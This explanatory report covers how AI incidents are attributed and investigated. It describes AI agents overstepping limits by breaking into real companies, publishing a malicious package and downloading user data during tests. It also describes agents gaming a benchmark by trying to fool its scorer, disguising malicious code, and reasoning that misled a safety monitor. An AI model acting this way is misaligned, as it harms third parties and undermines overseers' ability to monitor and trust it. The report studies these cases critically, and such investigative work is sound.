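Links between clues can also strengthen a case. If Company D's staff always shut down agents they find on outside websites, a visit and a stop would occur together in 40% of the cases where Company D is responsible and in only 0.8% of the others. The pair would then be 50 times as likely if Company D is responsible, rather than the 30 times she gets by treating the clues separately. This is why the order of the visits and the stop on the German wiki matters so much.

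Nobody can measure most of these probabilities, so an answer like 98% looks more precise than it is. The calculation is still useful because it makes investigators write down a rival explanation for every clue and ask whether a single story could explain several of them. It also shows how much counting each OpenAI-style name as a new clue can inflate the odds. With a ratio of 10 for each name, three independent names would multiply the odds by 1,000, but if two of them are copies of the first, the correct multiplier is close to 10.

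Real attackers have planted false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained data that matched the tools of a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had forged the match, and in 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

### Grouping activity before naming anyone

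Security companies often avoid naming a culprit at first. Their analysts group intrusions that share tools, servers or habits into a cluster and give it a neutral label. When FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds espionage campaign in December 2020, it called the intruders UNC2452, with "UNC" short for "uncategorised". In April 2022 the company, by then called Mandiant, merged the cluster into APT29, a group it associates with Russian intelligence. In the meantime, other companies could use the evidence about UNC2452 to defend themselves without taking a view on Russia's involvement.

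The German wiki data would have suited this approach. De Marzo and colleagues found 3,099 account names after excluding three accounts that seemed to be human. Only 1,201 of these wrote on a page about the timed test. Another 753 spent the evening of 18 June saving links to a government dataset and never wrote on those pages. An analyst could treat the two groups as separate clusters until shared addresses or other evidence linked them. If one cluster later turned out to be someone else's work, the conclusions about the other would still hold.

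Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan set out a broader method in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), an influential security studies paper that divides attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how an intrusion worked, the operational level covers what the attacker was doing overall, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree that depends on the available time and skill and on the political stakes, and they reject the common view that an attack is either traceable or not.

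The four researchers did very well on the first two levels, showing how agents edited the wiki through a connection meant only for reading and used the wiki to pass answers to each other. The strategic level was harder because even a perfect account of the edits would not have identified the company that started the runs.

### Words for probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for this kind of judgement. Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually shortened to ICD 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase:

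| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the gardening example, the hoaxer weakens the case against Company D from "almost certain" to "very likely". Without the visits, the case weakens from "likely" to "unlikely".

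ICD 203 keeps probability separate from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. You can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. You might also think a rumour is probably true but have low confidence in that estimate, because it rests on one source you know little about. The directive tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers tend to merge them.

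American agencies generally reserve high confidence for judgements based on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration, and low confidence means it is thin or questionable. Agencies can agree on a judgement and still rate the evidence differently. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that the Russian government had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

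Before OpenAI's confirmation, a fair summary of the wiki evidence might have been: "OpenAI very likely ran these agents. Our confidence is moderate, because several of the clues could share a cause and we have seen no records from inside the company." A headline would have room only for the first sentence, but readers can learn from the second what sort of evidence could change the conclusion.

### When the developer names the culprit

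Developers also attribute activity to other people, and their claims deserve the same scrutiny. In a report on a covert influence campaign, OpenAI wrote that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". It gave some of its reasons. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers, and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia. Readers might want more evidence, because plenty of Russian speakers live elsewhere and VPNs make location harder to establish. But they can see what the claim is based on, and OpenAI named a country without accusing a government.

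In a November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" that the operators, whom it labelled GTG-1002, were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

This attribution includes at least three claims: the accounts belonged to a single operation, the operators were Chinese, and a state sponsored them. Anthropic was well placed to establish the first because it could compare the accounts' prompts, payments and connections. The third is the hardest to prove from a developer's records, since a government's instructions to its hackers are unlikely to appear in their prompts. The choice of targets is consistent with state espionage, but criminals and private contractors also attack banks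 and technology companies. Anthropic gave one confidence level for the whole attribution and did not publish the evidence linking the group to China or its government.

Security practitioners soon complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or the hashes of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. The report also had no code samples or recordings of network traffic. Without these, outsiders couldn't check whether they had been attacked or compare the group's methods with those of known Chinese hackers. Some critics asked why a Chinese state group would risk exposure by using an American company's model when it could run a Chinese one privately. The question is reasonable, but it is a weak objection because the group may have thought Claude was better at the job.

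Anthropic may have had several reasons to withhold evidence. Published indicators can show attackers how a company detected them, and attackers can replace a network address in minutes. Details might identify victims that want to stay anonymous, or help other criminals copy the method. Some of the best evidence was probably useless to outsiders, because a victim cannot search its logs for a Claude account number. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could act on information it kept from the public.

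These are good reasons to withhold some indicators, but they don't justify leaving out the reasoning. Anthropic could have said whether it relied on language, working hours, payment records, overlap with a known group or a tip from a government. It could have given separate confidence levels for the operators' nationality and for state sponsorship, and said whether any outside body had independently reached the same conclusion. It could have done all this without publishing any network addresses. Rid and Buchanan argue that releasing more detail makes an attribution more credible and lets other experts improve it. The German wiki case supports their argument, since outsiders found new sites within hours of getting the data.

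Anthropic's report is strong evidence that someone used Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Readers mostly have to trust Anthropic's judgement about the link to the Chinese state. Writers should therefore say that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, rather than state as fact that China carried it out.

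## What can be said about a system's beliefs and motives

Anthropic published two accounts of the same break-ins in 2026, six weeks apart, and gave different explanations for why its models attacked real organisations. In July the company blamed a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. In September it backed away from that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. The September account adds a fourth incident but otherwise largely agrees with the first on what the models did.

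### Two explanations for the same attacks

In each incident, Anthropic had given a model a capture-the-flag task and told it, wrongly, that it had no internet access. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning text described the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the test's fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
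| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's systems after its own target shut down, and stopped after recognising the company's name | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, until near the end |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise, but not simulated |

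In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic called the models' mistake arguably reasonable because the prompt had ruled out internet access and because cybersecurity tests often include realistic details.

But the July account already contained evidence against this explanation. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself out of the worry by arguing that it didn't recognise the security certificates and that the computers gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct.

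In September, Anthropic identified two problems: "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness", or persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Neither amounts to malice, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

A bad network setting is a less embarrassing explanation for a developer than a badly behaved model. The September account is therefore more credible, because Anthropic was correcting itself in a way that made the company look worse.

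### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5's chain of thought mostly supports the July account. In its reasoning, the model treated 72% of the results it got back from other computers as products of a simulation, and did not address whether another 27% were simulated. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the model clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet, and in one of them it retracted this at the next step.

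However, reasoning text can leave out things that influenced a model's answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models' reasoning mentioned it only 20–30% of the time. Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, regard reasoning text as suggestive evidence that people should be careful not to over-interpret.

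Reasoning text can also persuade its reader. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitors, an AI system that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning.

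This weakness also matters for claims about the number of incidents. Anthropic's July search relied on AI agents and missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The company then widened the search from 141,006 runs to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

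Claude caught the Mythos 5 incident even though that model's reasoning was very persuasive, which is reassuring. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, so finding them again is weak evidence of how many unfamiliar ones the search would miss. A careful writer would say that Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, not that there were only four.

### Asking the model, and asking fresh copies

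Investigators can also cut off a transcript partway through, add a question from a human, and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading its package, around action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

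The model became more sure that it was in a simulation even as evidence accumulated that the internet was real. If the prompt had simply misled the model, it would probably have become less sure. The increase suggests that it was building on its own earlier statements.

The model's answers also depended on who the question said would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also took answers in which the model had admitted some chance of real harm, and asked the model why it was continuing. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and these two answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief.

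Leading questions can produce misleading answers. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model answered every time that it did not. The model may have considered authorisation properly for the first time, or it may have been going along with the questioner. Answers are better evidence if they stay the same when investigators change the wording.

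Anthropic also showed individual results from the Mythos 5 transcript to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had labelled 1% that way in the original run. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence.

This comparison exaggerates the bias, though. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each result was real, while the original run often didn't address the question. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the prompt's false statement about internet access, which could reasonably have led the original run to treat real results as simulated. The experiment shows that context changed how the model read the evidence, but not how much of that change was unreasonable.

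The same test is fairer to the internal research model, because Anthropic drew the results from a period when that model was debating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of the results to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This gap is much smaller but still substantial.

### Changing the evidence

If a belief is driving a model's behaviour, changing the belief should change the behaviour. Anthropic tested this by resampling. It cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence, and ran the model from there many times.

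The July explanation fit Mythos 5's behavior poorly. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. The upload plan stopped completely only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the computer was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

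Mythos 5 would mostly stop if it was told plainly that the target was real, but not if it only thought it might be. "Reckless" is a reasonable word for this, whatever the model believed during the original run.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already described the company as real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed it had permission when it acted, so "it thought it was in a simulation" is the wrong description of this incident.

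Resampling also undermined a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. In July, Anthropic said that the internal research model, its newest, had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. Anthropic considered this consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later reran the model from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

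The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model's view of the target did affect whether it backed off. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always did when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real.

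Resampling has its own problems. An edited transcript may not look natural, and in longer reruns another Claude model had to simulate the outside computers. The model's earlier actions also remain in the transcript and may encourage it to continue. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all.

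Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling is probably better evidence of why a model acted, because it doesn't depend on the model understanding its own behaviour or reporting it honestly. A badly calibrated grader also distorts a comparison between two conditions less than it distorts a single percentage.

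### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Anthropic used an experimental tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of English. At 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning contained an explicit statement that its environment was simulated. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description contained a signal that the environment was real.

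This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But there was no such signal in the other 81% of cases, and the tool can produce false descriptions. The tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic considers these results weak evidence and found nothing to show that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

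Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical, arguing in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs, desires or intentions in a model's internals are too fragile to identify them reliably. The Mythos 5 case fits their argument fairly well. The activation readings are interesting mainly because they agree with the follow-up questions and edited transcripts, and they are not enough on their own to support a claim about the model's beliefs.

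### Repeating the incident in a simulation

Four incidents are too few to measure how a model tends to behave, so Anthropic built a simulation of them. The simulation gave models a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

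The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%, so these figures don't show steady progress. Opus 4.7 was the model that downloaded a real company's user data, so its low score also shows that the test relates only loosely to real incidents.

"Severely harmful" covers actions ranging from faking an identity to breaking into a third party's system. An AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Anthropic also doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in normal use.

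The biggest limitation is that the models were right about being in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people or accounts it met were bots or actors. The test is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but the 82% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack a system it recognised as real.

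### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July, one day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI offered a motive. It wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. It also said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the "hyperfocused" explanation, and Fortune (2026) reported that the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions. Most readers would have imagined the models cheating, like a student who steals the answers to an exam.

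Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these by accident. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out the formula that generated the flags, so they could already produce the right answers.

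The agents thought having the flags wasn't enough. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

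This sequence is the best support for the conclusion, since an agent that can already generate the answer has less reason to steal it. Wijk and colleagues also had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. The analysts tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. When they had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%.

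The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they caution that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might download old transcripts to copy a solution, to study the scorer, or both. Many agents had no clear plan and just hoped to find something useful. The investigators also tagged 25 of the 100 as following an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help their peers, so attributing a single motive to "the agents" is a simplification. "Mainly to learn how the test was scored" is a fair summary, as long as readers know it is a best judgement.

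OpenAI's August technical report says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. It describes the attack as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. OpenAI's July statement was right that the agents had a narrow goal related to the test, but it was wrong to refer to "all evidence" when OpenAI had barely begun to investigate.

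There is better evidence that agents knew the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues scanned samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few agents held back on ethical grounds, including one that declined to take part.

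An admission that the target was off limits is more convincing than Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Biased reasoning produces excuses for carrying on, but it is hard to see why it would produce such an admission.

### "Lied", "rogue" and "schemed"

Researchers were arguing over this kind of language before the 2026 incidents. Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Excitement about this research faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

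Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers were repeating the ape researchers' mistakes. They say the AI researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, didn't define what would count as scheming, and used words like "pretend" and "willing" without enough evidence. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and tricked them by posing as a blind person. People who tell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

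Many of the criticised experiments used invented scenarios that pushed a model towards bad behaviour. This objection is weaker for the 2026 incidents, in which agents broke into real organisations and nobody had set out to provoke the break-ins. The warning about anecdotes still applies, because one run is enough to show that a model did something but not that it tends to do it, as Anthropic found when it reran its research model.

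The main reply to this critique is that words like "believed" and "wanted" help to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behaviour in this way the intentional stance. You can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without deciding whether it has real desires. Avoiding the word "wants" would make the description longer and no more accurate.

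Other writers question the reasons for refusing to use such words. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models, one based on their failures to generalise and the other on how they came to behave as they do, and concludes that neither is decisive. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a machine has done something that would normally count as evidence of intelligence, then dismiss it as imitation.

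The reply is convincing, but some claims fail the standard it sets. If "believed" is justified because it predicts behaviour, a writer should check whether it does. If Opus 4.7 believed it had permission, a notice refusing permission should have deterred it, and it did. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence to the contrary should have deterred it, and mostly it didn't. The research model falls in between, since its behaviour changed reliably only when Anthropic wrote the conclusion into its reasoning.

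Saying that a system "lied" requires more than showing that its statement was false. Summerfield and colleagues say that a deceiver must also have an accurate picture of the truth. Nobody has established that Mythos 5 had one when it made its statements about the simulation. The case for deception is much stronger for the agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it "Temporary CI network diagnostics". The agent had written the malicious code itself, so "disguised" is accurate and "deceptive" is reasonable.

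Scheming usually means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. That definition doesn't fit Anthropic's incidents, in which the company found no attempt at concealment. The Hugging Face attackers did plan for days to fool the scorer and often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. A report can therefore fairly say that they schemed to cheat on a test, but saying that they "schemed against humans" would go beyond the evidence.

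"Rogue" is the least useful of the three because it has no agreed meaning. Some readers will think the agent broke the rules, and others will think it turned against its developer or pursued its own aims. "Attacked systems outside the test" is still short and much clearer.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Suppose Company D investigates why its agent copied the dental-supplies firm's records. The evidence it publishes would support different wording:

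| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's actions | "The agent copied 600 customer records." This supports nothing about belief or motive. |
| The agent's reasoning text | "In its reasoning text, the agent described the firm as fictional." |
| Reasoning text, plus answers that stay the same when investigators reword the question | "The agent consistently described the firm as fictional, including when questioned." |
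| Reruns in which signs that the firm is real make the agent stop | "The agent appears to have copied the records because it took the firm to be fictional." |
| Reruns in which those signs change what the agent writes but not what it does | "The agent called the firm fictional, but in reruns it carried on even after writing that the firm might be real." |
| Activation readings that conflict with the reasoning text | "Readings of the model's internal activity weakly suggest that it had doubts." Use this only alongside stronger evidence. |
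| Repeated runs in a simulation | "In simulations, the model copied the records in 40% of runs." This is not a real-world rate. |
| AI analysts' labels for the motives of many agents | "Most of the agents appear to have wanted the records to complete their task, according to an AI-assisted review." |
| A false statement, plus separate evidence that the agent had the correct information | "The agent deceived the firm's staff." |

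## Who investigates, and on what terms

Full transcripts, reruns and activation readings require access that only the developer can give. In most of the 2026 cases, whoever ran the agents investigated first. OpenAI and Anthropic later brought in outsiders, and California's attorney general investigated OpenAI before suing it. Each of these investigators had a stake in the result or depended on someone who did. Air accident investigators work under rules meant to avoid both problems.

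### How air accident investigation works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the treaty that governs civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered or operated can each send a representative. Under Annex 13, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent more accidents. It cannot apportion blame or liability, though courts and regulators can do so separately.

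In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB's investigation shows how the rules work and where they fall short.

The NTSB can legally enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas, so a manufacturer can't decide whether an investigation happens or which files investigators see. These powers don't guarantee quick or complete evidence. Two months after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the NTSB's chair told a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't named the people on the team that handled its doors. Subpoenas also couldn't produce records that nobody had made or kept. Boeing could find no record of anyone removing the plug at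 the factory, and the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the flight.

The NTSB also needs people who know the aircraft in detail, and many of them work for the manufacturer. It therefore makes companies such as Boeing parties to the investigation. A party contributes engineers, who help to gather facts under the NTSB's direction, and it can propose findings. It can't send lawyers or insurers, and it takes no part in the NTSB's own analysis. There is still a risk of bias. RAND, a research organisation that reviewed the NTSB at the end of the 1990s, warned that the companies most likely to become parties are also the most likely to be sued over the crash.

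Parties may not discuss the evidence publicly during the investigation. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters non-public details and its own view of what had gone wrong, so the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the agency was producing. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have risked a sanction for announcing on 21 July that "all evidence" pointed to a particular motive. An AI version of the rule would need an exception for urgent warnings to victims.

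Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days. The NTSB published its report on 6 February 2024, 32 days after the blowout. The agency said that four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place appeared to have been missing, but did not say who was at fault. An early factual report lets airlines and regulators act, and spares investigators from guessing at causes to satisfy the public.

Facts can still lead readers to a conclusion. India's preliminary report on the Air India crash of June 2025 described the engines' fuel switches moving to the cut-off position. It also summarised an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. Some news outlets soon suggested that a pilot had cut off the fuel deliberately. The NTSB's chair called such reports premature and speculative.

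The NTSB separates facts from analysis. Investigators put factual reports, interviews and test results in a public file, and the agency's board later votes on the probable cause at a public meeting. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can go back to the file. The investigations aren't meant to assign blame, but they can name a company's failure. In one case, in June 2025, the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

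Federal law bars the use of the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, in civil suits for damages. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. The bar keeps the board's conclusions from deciding lawsuits and gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The same rule for AI would cover a claim for compensation by Hugging Face, but it might not cover a state's suit for court-ordered changes like those California is seeking from OpenAI.

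### Six days at OpenAI

METR published a proposal for investigating AI incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave. It also wants independent researchers to lead or closely review the inquiries into the worst ones. Investigators would establish what the agents did and why, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

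METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could go further and retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

The OpenAI inquiry was of the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with the company. Six closely matched METR's list and covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something more harmful, or how training had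 produced the behaviour.

The investigation also left out OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In late June, within the period, on-call staff advised letting a run continue, but none of the seven questions covered that advice.

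OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators wrote up the gaps in their evidence, the company invited them back twice in August and gave them more data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. Closing off the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented reruns like those Anthropic used in its September account.

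METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for its AI analysts to use. The credits do not look like a bribe, but they made the inquiry depend on OpenAI's product and on usage limits that the company raised tenfold over the three visits.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust the investigators about how much it mattered. In aviation investigations, the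 NTSB decides what to publish, rather than the company, and it can release even a trade secret to protect health and safety after hearing from the owner.

The three investigators also knew that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and they admitted that this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR had made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four developers shared internal information. METR said it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

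METR deserves credit for publishing these admissions. Outsiders can't tell which sentences changed, but the admissions suggest that readers should trust what the OpenAI report states more than its tone, and shouldn't read much into what it omits.

Some critics praised the investigators' work but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They wanted outside investigators to have as much access as the NTSB has, and as much control over their own reports. The complaint is fair, because the investigators didn't check OpenAI's safeguards or response, and people who hear that independent researchers investigated the attack may assume they did.

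The access was still worth having. METR had no legal right to see the transcripts, so without the agreement there would probably have been only OpenAI's account. Within a month of the agreement, the investigators had corrected the company's explanation of the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues call the arrangement an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for sharing evidence about what agents did, but a weak one for holding a developer to account, because it excluded the questions about the company itself.

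### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has offered broader terms. On 9 September it announced that METR would independently investigate its four incidents. It promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. Anthropic had already come across the transcripts containing the fourth incident while assembling material to share with METR.

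METR could check some findings that outsiders have had to take on trust. For example, Anthropic searched its training process for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It had also studied the fourth incident in much less depth than the others. People without an agreement can check some things themselves because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript.

METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications that runs to 5 November, does not include a report on the incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November, so METR may have needed more time.

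Readers could easily mistake two other METR publications for the missing report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much deeper access for that study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

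A company's power to veto a report therefore doesn't reliably predict how much evidence readers will see. The review that Anthropic could have blocked was published in full, probably because it contained little that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The investigators with deeper access had more to leave out because they saw more.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting employee-level access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic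 can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are much better than OpenAI's. But legal privilege could be a large exception, because companies often have lawyers direct their internal investigations after a breach.

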